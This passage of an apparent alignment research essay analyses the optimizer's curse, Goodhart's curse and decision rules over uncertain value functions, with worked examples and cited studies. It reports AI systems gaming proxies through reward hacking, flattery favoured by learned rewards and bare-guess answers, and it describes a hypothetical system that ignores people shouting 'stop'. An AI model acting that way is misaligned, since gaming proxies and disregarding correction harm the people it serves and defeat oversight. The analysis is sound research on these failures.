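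A limit set separately for each option remains valid for the chosen option if chance settles the uncertain quantity after the choice and independently of it. Suppose a trader picks one of 1,000 towns for a market stall, and the takings depend on that day's weather. If the trader knows the odds, and the takings in each town have a 97.5% chance of reaching that town's lower limit, then the takings in the chosen town have the same chance. The trader chose before the weather happened, so he could not have picked the town for its lucky weather.

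The same reasoning applies to a second set of estimates whose errors are independent of those in the first. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that a designer who chooses with the first set and forecasts with the second gets an unbiased forecast. Errors in a learned value function, by contrast, exist before the search begins. Errors in the trader's weather odds would too, if the trader had estimated those odds from a few past days.

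### Small errors in linear programs

Operations researchers met the problem in ordinary engineering calculations. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. Many coefficients in these programs are numbers they call "ugly reals", such as −8.598819, which probably describe physical devices or processes that nobody can measure so precisely. They solved each program as if its data were exact, then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 programs, the original solution violated some constraint of the changed program by more than 50% of that constraint's right-hand side.

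Lecture slides from Stanford CME 307, an optimization course, work through one constraint from PILOT4, a program in the same library. With errors of up to 0.1%, the worst-case violation is 450%. Random errors of that size break the constraint half the time, and in 18% of cases the violation exceeds 150%. A solution that meets the constraint with nothing to spare would be expected to fail half the time, since errors in either direction are equally likely. Linear programs normally have solutions like this, because using up any slack could usually improve the score.

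The antenna that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed shows a second source of fragility, a dependence on huge contributions canceling almost perfectly. The antenna combines 40 rings, and the designer chooses each ring's weight so that the antenna responds in one range of directions and hardly at all in the others. On paper, the best design had an unwanted response of 0.018, against a wanted response of about 1. When the weights were off by up to 0.1%, the unwanted response rose to between 97 and 536. Given the largest response a ring can have, errors that small can have such an effect only if the absolute values of the weights add up to at least 170,000.

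Robust designs avoided this with little loss of performance. An antenna designed for an ellipsoidal set of errors had an unwanted response of 0.065, which hardly changed when the weights were wrong. In the NETLIB programs, protection against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

In these experiments, the solver selected for designs with no slack and for delicate cancellations, which made later errors damaging. This is not quite the optimizer's curse, because Ben-Tal and Nemirovski added the errors after solving the problems, so the solver could not have selected for them.

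### Portfolios that look too safe

In finance, an investor estimates returns and risks from past data, and these estimates already contain errors when an optimizer uses them to look for the best portfolio. Richard Michaud described the result in 1989 as "error maximization".

El Karoui (2010), in *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs*, calculated how much risk such an investor overlooks. The investor wants the portfolio with the lowest variance for a given return, and estimates the variances and correlations of p assets from n observations. If returns are normal and independent over time, the variance that the optimizer reports is roughly

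1 − p/n

times the true minimum. With 100 assets and a year of about 250 trading days, the factor is 0.6. A reported standard deviation of 10% would then correspond to a true minimum of about 12.9%. The investor's actual portfolio is riskier still, because only the ideal portfolio attains the minimum.

The estimated variance of any portfolio chosen before seeing the data is unbiased, so the underestimate comes from the search. El Karoui illustrates this with uncorrelated assets that all have a variance of 1, which makes every combination of a given size equally risky. But with p = 100 assets and n = 250 observations, the combination that looks safest has an estimated variance of only (1 − √(p/n))², or about 0.14. An optimizer that minimizes risk will invest heavily in it. Heavier-tailed returns make the underestimation worse. The bootstrap, which resamples the data and is a common way to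 estimate bias, generally gives wrong answers here.

A worst-case calculation can offset the effect. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) defined out-of-sample disappointment as the probability that the chosen decision's true expected cost exceeds its predicted cost. They looked for the method that raises cost predictions as little as possible while making this probability fall at a chosen exponential rate r as data accumulate. The only solution is a form of distributionally robust optimization that predicts, for each decision, the highest expected cost over all probability distributions within a relative entropy distance r of the observed frequencies.

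At r = 0.01, the probability of disappointment falls roughly as exp(−0.01T) with T observations, so it is about 0.7% after 500 observations. This protection requires a safety margin proportional to √r times the observed standard deviation of the cost. Nature's choice of the worst distribution in the set corrects for the designer's own selection. Unlike a confidence region, the set does not have to contain the true distribution with any particular probability. Van Parys and colleagues contrast their criterion with Henry Lam's, which concerns the probability that predicted costs exceed true costs for all decisions at once.

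The guarantee assumes that the observations come from the same distribution that will determine the cost, whatever the designer decides. Data about a value function seldom meet that condition, because people have judged only some of the options a search can reach.

### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He called the combination Goodhart's curse. A powerful system that searches for high values of a proxy tends to find options where the proxy exceeds the true value. This can happen even if the system has no information about the true values and no goal of working against them. A more powerful system searches more options and can find smaller flaws in the proxy.

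Yudkowsky stresses that a search favors options with imprecise estimates. In one of his examples, five actions are worth 10 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Five others are worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. A search for the highest estimate picks one of the −20 actions about nine times in ten.

The curse can persist even if the system treats its value function as an estimate to improve. Yudkowsky distinguishes the true values, the formal target (the designers' definition of what the system should learn), and the system's current estimate of that target. Learning brings the estimate closer to the target but does not correct mistakes in the target itself, so the search keeps selecting options that the target overrates.

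A designer might also make the system avoid options whose value it is unsure of, much as the max-min rule avoids options that score low under some member of V. This works if the system is highly uncertain about the target wherever its error is large. Yudkowsky expects a wide search to find options where the system is confident but wrong.

Suppose a designer has a million options, all truly worth 0, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 10 for 1,000 of them and 1 for the rest. The designer subtracts 5.45 standard deviations from each estimate, the margin that covers a million options with normal errors. If the system uses the correct standard deviation for each option, the highest estimate among the noisy ones, about 32, loses 54.5 and is too low to be chosen. If the system uses a standard deviation of 1 for every option, that estimate loses only 5.45, and the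 option wins with a supposedly guaranteed value of about 27, although its true value is 0.

A system's uncertainty about its target can protect against an error in that target, and more knowledge can remove the protection. Yudkowsky imagines a system given a flawed target that defines human values by reference to human brains. At first, the system knows little about brains, so it is cautious and treats people's objections as evidence. Later it scans a brain and concludes that, by the definition it was given, people most want heroin. It is then no longer uncertain about the target, so it learns nothing new when people shout "stop".

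A system cautious enough never to underestimate its errors might never act. Its programmers would then be tempted to switch the caution off in cases that seemed safe, and the search could select for mistakes in their definition of "safe".

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies. If a proxy and the true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the option with the highest proxy is still the best way to get a high true value, and searching harder yields a higher one.

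A small change can spoil this favorable case. Suppose true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy scores all other options perfectly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Yet an option that scores 10 almost certainly has a true value between −1 and 1 and a large error, because a true value of 10 is far rarer. The winner's true value stays at about 1 however high its score. Reducing the errors on the best options has made the search less useful, because chance overestimates no longer raise those options' scores enough to compete.

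The search does active harm if the feature that raises the proxy tends to accompany low true value. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is a spurious feature that people's recorded choices happened to reward, and α measures how well the reward is aligned. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimization. Suppose a model gives a plain answer (q = 0.9, s = 0) and a flattering one (q = 0.5, s = 1) equally often. With α = 0.5, their rewards are 0.45 and 0.75. At λ = 0.1, training makes the flattering answer 20 times as likely as the plain one, and average acceptability falls from 0.70 to 0.52.

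### Noise and unfamiliar territory

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can go wrong. In the adversarial variant, other people or systems with different goals interfere, like the attacker who studies a port's defenses. In the causal variant, the decision maker's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a builder's windmills slow the wind that made the site attractive. The regressional and extremal variants require only selection pressure.

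The optimizer's curse is a regressional effect. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. The effect makes forecasts too optimistic, but if the noise is independent of the goal, the search does no harm on average. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the term "overoptimization" for a worse condition, in which further increases in the proxy reduce the true reward.

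Extremal effects can produce that condition. They occur when the search moves into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal differs from the one observed. Sometimes the relationship itself changes, as when an instrument underreports wind speeds above its design limit. In other cases the relationship is the same everywhere, but a simple model captures it only within the observed range.

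Suppose the true value of an answer x pages long is x − x²/10, and people have judged only answers of up to one page. The rule "value equals length" is then off by at most 0.1 on those answers. If the system can write up to 20 pages, the rule gives its longest answer a score of 20, but that answer's true value is −20. The best length is five pages.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the usual safeguards miss such an error. A planner chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1 using a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on historical data with randomly assigned treatments, then estimates the benefit on a separate sample. If the true best level is 0.9, the chosen level is predicted to achieve 95% of the best possible outcome, but the real outcome is zero. Splitting the sample removes bias from random noise, but here the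 model is wrong at the chosen level, and a second sample from the same historical distribution leads to the same mistake.

Several models can all fail in the same way. In the answer-length example, a cautious designer might let V contain every straight line through zero with a slope between 0.9 and 1, all of which fit the one-page answers to within 0.1. The max-min rule would still choose the 20-page answer, with a guaranteed value of 18.

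## Which decision rules favour options on which the value functions disagree?

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* predicts that a search will find options that a value function overrates. When a designer has several candidate value functions and one overrates an option, the others will often score it lower. Some decision rules favour options on which the value functions disagree, but others are neutral or work against them.

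### Three options and five rules

Suppose the admissible set V has three members, v1, v2 and v3, and an AI system can choose option A, B or C. The true value function is v2, but the designer does not know this.

| Option | v1 | v2 (true) | v3 | Average | Highest | Lowest | Largest regret | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 13 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
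| C | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Maximizing v1 alone leads to B, which v1 scores at 13 but is really worth 2. The average also favors B, at (13 + 2 + 9)/3 = 8, over C at (7 + 7 + 8)/3 = 7.3 and A at 6. The best-case rule, which ranks options by their highest score, favors B too, at 13 compared with 8 for C and 6 for A.

The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines regret as the gap between an option's value and the best value available in the same state of the world. Here each value function counts as a state. The best available scores are 13 under v1, 7 under v2 and 9 under v3. A's regrets are therefore 7, 1 and 3, B's are 0, 5 and 0, and C's are 6, 0 and 1. The largest regrets are 7 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C, so this rule also chooses B.

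Only the max-min rule chooses C, because C's lowest score is 7, compared with 6 for A and 2 for B. C's true value is also 7.

The other rules do badly because v2 happens to be true. If v1 were true, B would be worth 13 and C 7, and if v3 were true, B would be worth 9 and C 8. A designer who thought the three functions equally likely would have good reason to pick B. The max-min rule also rejects A, the only option on which the functions agree completely. It penalizes low scores, so disagreement counts against an option only when one of the functions gives that option a low score.

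### When disagreement raises an option's score

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best-case and max-min rules, which gives an option's highest score a weight of α and its lowest score a weight of 1 − α. The result equals

midpoint + (α − ½) × disagreement,

where the midpoint lies halfway between the two scores. Disagreement raises an option's score if α is above one half and lowers it if α is below. B and C both have a midpoint of 7.5, so any α above one half selects B and any α below it selects C.

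Averaging the value functions' scores neither favours nor penalises disagreement. If one function's score for an option rises by 3 and another's falls by 3, the functions may disagree more, but the average stays the same.

These tendencies grow stronger as the search covers more options. Suppose 1,000 options are all truly worth 0, and three value functions score them with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The disagreement on a randomly picked option averages 1.7.

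| Rule | Average score of the chosen option | Average disagreement on it |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| v1 alone | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Average | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Max-min | 1.4 | 0.7 |

A search on v1 alone favors options on which the functions disagree, because it picks an option with an extreme v1 score and ordinary scores from the other two. The max-min rule needs three high scores at once, so it picks an option on which the functions agree unusually well. Despite this agreement, all three functions overrate the option, by 1.4 or more on average.

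*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains why the average is neutral. It splits the errors of a group of judges into a part that makes them disagree, which cancels in the average, and a shared part, which does not. A search on the average can exploit only the shared part. If the errors of the three functions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average overrates its chosen option by 2.6 instead of 1.9, while typical disagreement falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Adding more functions with the same correlation would never bring the overestimate below 2.3.

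Averaging is no longer neutral when errors are heavy-tailed, because one enormous score can dominate the average. An option scoring 30, 0 and 0 averages 10 and would beat B. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes language models that, when trained on the average of several reward models, quickly find responses that some but not all of the reward models overrate. The max-min rule does much better in such cases. With three independent functions and the heavy-tailed errors from the previous section, its choice among 1,000 worthless options scores about 1.1, compared with about 8 for a search on v1 alone.

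### Regret depends on the other options

The minimax regret rule is the max-min rule applied after subtracting each function's best score from all its scores. An option's regret under a function is that best score minus the option's own score. The two rules therefore agree if every function has the same best score. In the first table they disagree because v1 gives B a 13, so choosing C has a regret of 6 under v1.

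Under minimax regret, adding an option that would not itself be chosen can change which option is. Suppose the system discovers an option that scores 0, 10 and 0. The best score under v2 rises to 10, which raises B's largest regret from 5 to 8, and C now has the smallest, at 6. The new option's own largest regret is 13, so it affects the choice only by raising the best score under v2. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes the similar point that a bound on regret for one set of feasible policies does not generally hold for another. A wide search keeps adding options, and so keeps changing the best scores used to calculate regret.

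The regret rule has an advantage over the max-min rule when one function gives every option a low score. Add a function v4 that scores A at 1 and both B and C at 0. The max-min rule switches to A, because every option's lowest score comes from v4. The regret rule still chooses B, because no choice can lose more than one point under v4.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use minimax regret to train agents. In one example, a mouse must find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of training mazes, and training accepts any policy within 1% of the best average score, then training can accept a mouse that always runs to the corner. An adversary that picks mazes with high regret will move the cheese until the mouse learns to follow it. A max-min adversary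 might instead pick mazes in which even the best mouse does badly, and the mouse would learn little from them. In their grid-world experiments, regret-based training was more robust than standard training, though it did not always find a policy with minimal regret.

They were uncertain about the maze but assumed that the reward for reaching the cheese was reliable, so their benchmarks were correct. When the value functions themselves are uncertain, a benchmark such as v1's score of 13 may be too high, and the regret rule will still treat it as a real opportunity.

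### A sliding scale from average to minimum

Designers do not have to choose between a plain average and a plain minimum. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a family of rules that connects them. They treat the reward r of an answer as uncertain, with a probability distribution that might come from several reward models. The pessimistic score is

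−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over that distribution and log is the natural logarithm. The optimistic score is

β log E[exp(r/β)].

For option B with β = 10, the pessimistic calculation averages exp(−1.3) = 0.273, exp(−0.2) = 0.819 and exp(−0.9) = 0.407. The result is 0.499, and −10 × log 0.499 is 6.95. Giving the three functions equal probability throughout produces these scores:

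| β | B, pessimistic | C, pessimistic | B, optimistic | C, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 | 7.24 | 11.92 | 7.45 |
| 10 | 6.95 | 7.32 | 8.96 | 7.34 |
| 30 | 7.65 | 7.33 | 8.34 | 7.34 |

A very large β turns both scores into the average, while a β near zero turns the pessimistic score into the minimum and the optimistic score into the maximum. As β increases, the pessimistic rule switches from C to B between 15 and 16. The optimistic rule chooses B at every setting, because disagreement can only add to its scores.

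The pessimistic formula is also a game against Nature. Nature chooses new probabilities for the value functions to minimize an option's expected score plus a penalty, which is β times the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the old. For option B at β = 10, Nature raises v2's probability from 33% to 55%, which lowers B's expected score from 8 to 5.90. Adding the penalty of 1.05 gives B a pessimistic score of 6.95. For option C, Nature leaves the probabilities almost unchanged because the value functions nearly agree. The weights therefore depend on the option, whereas an average applies the same weights to every option.

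If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the pessimistic score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β) and the optimistic score is μ + σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues recommend the pessimistic formula as a default for small groups of reward models. Coste and colleagues had already tested a similar variance penalty, whose size they set separately.

With other distributions, this shortcut can go wrong. At β = 1 it gives B a score of about −2.3, although no function scores B below 2. It can also penalize an option for a high score. An option scoring 7, 7 and 20 is at least as good as C under every function, but the 20 makes its variance so large that the shortcut prefers C whenever β is below about 4.7. This violates dominance, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* reports that decision theorists agree on that principle. The exact pessimistic formula cannot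 violate dominance in this way, because raising any score raises the result. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five reward models, Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at about 71%, so a search could favor answers for which the sample happens to underestimate the disagreement.

Optimism makes sense when a system can still learn. If it tries B once and people report that B is worth 2, the designer can rule out v1 and v3. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) applies this idea by adding an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward, collecting people's preferences between the resulting answers, and re-estimating the reward. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that earlier bonuses could fail to direct the search toward uncertain answers and proposes a replacement. When no correction will follow, or a single bad choice could do great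 harm, the same bonus only makes an overrated option more likely to be chosen. Researchers who train on a fixed set of comparisons have therefore often preferred pessimism. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over several estimated rewards.

### Armstrong's case for averaging

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a designer should average over candidate value functions rather than take their minimum. His main objection is that taking the minimum discards what the designer knows about trade-offs. Suppose exactly one of a trillion trillion variables must stay positive, and nobody knows which. A designer who averages will accept a setback in one variable for a large enough benefit, since that variable almost certainly doesn't matter. Under the max-min rule,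 the designer has to treat every variable as indispensable.

There is no limit to how much the max-min rule will give up under one value function to raise the lowest expected score. Suppose the present situation is worth 1,000,000 under one value function and 0 under another. The system can take a gamble that reduces the first value to 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of raising the second to 1. The gamble raises the lowest expected score from 0 to 0.000001, so the max-min rule accepts it and gives up 999,999 points under the first function. The equal-weight average would fall from 500,000 to about 0.5, so a rule that maximizes that average would reject the gamble.

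Armstrong also argues that extreme behavior can be correct. In *When Goodharting Is Optimal* (2020), a robot earns one point for each turn it spends on the correct square, and it assigns a 50.1% probability to the left square being correct. Over 1,000 turns, staying on the left earns 501 points on average, though it risks earning nothing. Dividing the time equally earns slightly less than 500, because the robot loses a few turns crossing over.

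Averaging the value functions makes the robot cautious if each additional turn on the correct square is worth less than the one before. Suppose n turns on the correct square are worth √n. Staying left is then worth 0.501 × √1,000, or about 15.8, on average, while dividing the time equally is worth about √500, or 22.4. The robot hedges because going from 500 turns on the correct square to none now loses more value than going from 500 to 1,000 gains.

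*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives a longer example with 1,005 variables. People care about five known ones and 100 of the other 1,000, but the system does not know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and extra spending on a variable has diminishing returns. If the system maximizes only the known variables, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. If it maximizes the expected average of the 105 that matter, it also spends on the others but almost abandons "stiff" variables, which take 40 times as much spending to raise.

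Armstrong then replaces the average of the 105 variables with their minimum, to express the idea that losing any one of them would be disastrous. The system still averages over its uncertainty about which variables matter. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that people care about none of them is only about 1.4%, so the system raises the stiff variables along with the others. Armstrong claims more generally that any good reason for using a minimum is also information that could improve the average, though he admits he has not fully proved this.

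A recent experiment shows how much such information can help. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. When trained on either the average or the minimum of the two rewards, Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, learned to reply with a bare guess and solved about 22% of held-out problems within four attempts. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers raised this to 58%, close to the 63% achieved by rewarding correctness alone. Using a known priority between the rewards therefore worked better than either standard formula. The experiment does not test Armstrong's claim directly, because its two rewards were parts of one goal, whereas members of V are rival accounts of the whole goal.

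Averaging over possible value functions corrects for a proxy's errors only if the designer has some information about which errors are more likely. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers a designer who knows that a proxy may be wrong but thinks every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite. The errors cancel in the average, so the system maximizes the proxy as if the proxy were certain to be correct.

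### What a weight can protect

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He asked why a weighted average of slightly wrong value functions would be safe to optimize if a single one is dangerous. The average may be a better proxy, but it is still imperfect, and a hard enough search could exploit its errors.

Demski stresses that a weight sets the rate at which one function's score trades against the others', and does not guarantee that function a share of the outcome. Suppose every function scores options from 0 to 1, and the true function has weight w. Lowering its score from 1 to 0 reduces the weighted average by w, while gains in the other functions' scores can raise it by up to 1 − w, so only a weight above one half rules out that trade.

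In the first table, C wins only if v2 has a weight of more than 41%, with v1 and v3 sharing the rest equally. At 50%, C scores 7.25 and B scores 6.5, but an option scoring 20, 2 and 20 would beat both with an average of 11. Even at 90%, an option scoring 60, 2 and 60 would still win. A wider search is more likely to find such options, where high scores on the other functions outweigh a low score on v2. The max-min rule would give both of these options a score of 2.

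Errors in the weights also make the average favor disagreement. If each weight wᵢ is wrong by δᵢ, the average for option x is wrong by the sum of δᵢvᵢ(x). Because the weights always add up to 1, the δᵢ add up to zero, and this error is at most

½ × (sum of the |δᵢ|) × disagreement.

An option on which all the value functions agree gets the right score whatever the weights. Suppose the evidence supports a weight of 50% for v2 and 25% for each of the others, but the designer uses equal weights. The average then overrates B by 1.5 and C by 0.08, and scores A correctly. A search for the highest average will favour options that the wrong weights overrate, and this error can be largest where the functions disagree most.

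Armstrong answered that Demski's one-half threshold assumes value to be roughly linear in resources. If the true function has steep losses whenever something essential is missing, a search cannot easily offset those losses with gains elsewhere. Demski agreed that such assumptions could help. He added that functions fitted to the same human data should overlap, which makes it harder for a plan to score well on most of them and very badly on one. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the system could ask people about any plan that scored very badly on a plausible function. Demski thought this would help only up to a point, since questions take time and effort to answer and the system might eventually be unable to tell the remaining functions apart.

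According to the *AISC team report* (2023), averaging would be optimal if the system's beliefs captured all the available information about its goals, but a real system probably couldn't have such beliefs. Prior probabilities are hard to specify, and the actions that look best are usually very different from those designers have data on.

Demski mentioned a third rule, which is to raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results. With equal weights, B's product is 13 × 2 × 9 = 234 and C's is 7 × 7 × 8 = 392, so this rule chooses C. An option worth 0 under any function with a positive weight gets a product of 0, however well it does under the others. But the choice depends on where each scale puts its zero. Adding 10 to every score changes the products to 5,244 for B and 5,202 for C, so the rule then chooses B.

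Armstrong's objection to the minimum is sound wherever a designer can compare gains under one value function with losses under another. His broader claim, that caution can go into the value functions, requires more than choosing weights. Demski imagined a system that is unsure whether its goal is paperclips or staples and can make ten paperclips, ten staples, or four objects that serve as both. The max-min rule chooses the four objects. No weighted average of the two counts does, because the four objects always average 4 and one of the other plans always averages at least 5. Averaging the square roots of the counts with equal weights does favour the four objects, by 2 to about 1.6. This puts the caution into the value functions, but the designer then has to know the right curvature over the whole range that the search can reach, and the *AISC team report* expects that kind of knowledge to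 be missing.

Demski shows that fixed weights can fail, but not that a minimum is better. The minimum uses no weights, so it avoids errors in them, but a single implausible function such as v4 can then decide the outcome. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, five reward models chose among a language model's 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. Of the 44 problems with at least one correct attempt, the minimum picked a correct answer for 13 and the average for 12. These numbers are too small to show which rule is better, especially since only about 3% of the language model's attempts were correct.

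Both rules also work only if at least one value function in V gives the bad option a low score. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that doing well on a whole set of proxies is no protection if they all leave out a feature that matters.

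## When can a search exploit the boundary of a set?

A search can exploit the boundary of an admissible set V only if the true value function v* lies outside V. Suppose v* is a member. For any option x, the max-min rule takes the lowest score that the members of V give x. Since v*(x) is one of those scores, the lowest cannot be above it:

v*(x) ≥ min over v in V of v(x).

Like the delivery firm's guarantee, this one covers every option at once, including those nobody has thought of. If the designer already has a plan whose lowest score is 5, the rule will choose that plan or one with a higher lowest score, so the true value of its choice is at least 5. Searching more options can raise this minimum but not lower it.

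The guarantee can also hold when v* is not in V. It holds whenever v* is a weighted average of members of V, because an average is never below the lowest number in it. For example, a health official might give equal weight to life-years and to the worst-off, although this mixed view was not in the official's set. The official would then value plan B at 5.5, which is above the plan's guaranteed 5.

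A search can exploit the boundary of V only if every member of V overrates the same option and that option's lowest score is higher than the lowest score of any other option. Few options meet both conditions, but the max-min rule will choose one that does.

### An option that every value function overrates

The max-min rule chose C from the three options in the earlier table. We can add an option E that all three value functions score at 9 but that is really worth −50.

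| Option | v1 | v2 | v3 | True value | Lowest over V | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 13 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 9 | −50 | 9 | 0 |

The max-min rule chooses E, whose lowest score under the three functions is 9. Minimax regret also chooses E, as does averaging the three functions, which gives E 9 and B 8. The best-case rule chooses B for its score of 13 and gets 2. It is the least cautious of these rules and does the least harm here only by luck.

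The true function matches v2 on A, B and C, so no amount of data on those options could distinguish the two. A designer looking for disagreement would find none on E. Only a judgment of E itself, or of something that resembles it in the relevant way, would provide useful evidence.

The rule can avoid E even if V does not contain v*. Suppose the designer adds a function to V that matches v2 on the first three options but scores E at 0. That score is wrong by 50 points, but it lowers E's minimum score to 0, so the rule selects C again. Any score below 7 would have the same effect. However, it is hard to include such a function in V before anyone has thought of E.

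*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same kind with a single value function. A system controls two switches at a railway junction that two trains are approaching. People value sending both trains straight on at 0.9, turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and turning both at 0, because the trains would crash. The system's value function matches people's values for the first three settings but scores the crash at 1.

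Even a value function that is wrong about only one state may not rule this out. Cross and colleagues consider a finite number of states with scores between 0 and 1, where training guarantees only that the system's function differs from the true one on at most a certain fraction of the states. They call a function catastrophic if optimizing it ever harder must drive the expected true value to its lowest possible level, whatever the optimization method. If people score no state at a perfect 1 and do not score all states the same, one wrong state is enough, because a function can copy the true scores everywhere except at the worst state and give that state a 1. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, so a function could be right about 99.9% of them and still be catastrophic.

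People who consider some states perfect are a little safer. If they consider k states perfect and use at least three different scores, a catastrophic function needs k + 1 errors, because it must overrate the worst state and underrate all k perfect states to make the worst state the clear winner.

### How far below the guarantee can the result fall?

When payoffs are linear in the unknown parameters, a small failure of containment does limited damage. Let u be a list of parameters and x a list of amounts, and let the payoff u·x be the sum of each parameter times its amount. Suppose the true u* lies outside U, at a distance ε from the nearest member u′. The shortfall, which is the amount by which the guarantee exceeds the true payoff, then satisfies

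(min over u in U of u·x) − u*·x ≤ (u′ − u*)·x ≤ ε × length of x.

The first step holds because u′ is in U, so the minimum cannot exceed the payoff at u′. The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two lists is at most the product of their lengths. With ε = 0.1 and no option longer than 10, the shortfall is at most 1. This limit applies to every option, so even if a search finds the one with the largest shortfall, the guarantee will be off by at most 1.

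A designer usually knows at best that a learned value function is close to v* on average over the reference distribution, the distribution of options on which people taught or checked it. Suppose this average error is at most ε. An option with probability p adds p times its own error to the average, so its error can be as large as ε/p. If training uses squared error and the root-mean-square error is at most ε, the limit is ε/√p. With ε = 0.01, the limits are as follows.

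| Probability of the option | Largest error if the average error is 0.01 | Largest error if the root-mean-square error is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

Errors can reach these limits. Every function in V could be right about all options except one, which the reference distribution produces with a probability of one in a million, and overrate that one by 10,000. A search for high scores would then return that option every time. An option that the reference distribution never produces adds nothing to either average, so its error has no limit. The set that Liu, Sun and Zheng build from a correlation with a proxy reward also depends on an average under a reference policy.

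Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for states described by several numbers between 0 and 1. In their setting, training guarantees that the system's function rarely differs from the true one by more than a chosen tolerance when states are drawn from a chosen distribution. Some function that meets this condition is catastrophic, however small the tolerance and however rare the larger errors. They construct such a function by adding a spike to the true function at its worst state, thin enough that sampling will almost never hit it.

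*When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal summary of the same research, concedes that such a function is not natural. The theorems show that catastrophic functions can pass the test, but not how often training would produce them. An estimate that treats simpler functions as more likely would depend on the language used to describe them, because that language determines which functions count as simple. The choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes.

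The two bounds differ because one limits the error at every option and the other limits only the average error. If some member of V were within ε of v* at every option, the shortfall would be at most ε for value functions too. According to the summary, a limit on the largest error would indeed exclude the worst cases, but it is infeasible to guarantee because a change at one state can completely alter the largest error. A linear formula automatically limits the largest error, because a mistake about a parameter affects every option in a known proportion.

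### Formulas that leave something out

That advantage disappears if the formula is wrong. Suppose the delivery firm's subcontractor charges 12 euros a load, less one euro for each day of delay, up to five days. Customers deduct 4 euros a load for each day of delay, but the firm's profit formula leaves this out. According to the formula, the firm earns 2,000 − 700 = 1,300 euros, whatever fuel costs, if it hands over all 100 loads to be delivered five days late. No other plan has a higher minimum, so the max-min rule chooses this one. Customers then deduct 2,000 euros, and the firm loses 700.

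The true fuel cost was in U, and every fuel cost in U gave this plan the same value, just as every value function did for option E.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people may care about one of those variables.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this warning into a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. Raising any attribute uses up resources, and each attribute has a lower limit. The designer gives the system a proxy that includes fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit. Otherwise the system could still raise its proxy score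 by reducing an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one.

Their example is a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of the squares of these four cannot exceed 100. Suppose the proxy counts only the first two, none of the four can fall below zero, and they start at 3, 3, 5 and 5.

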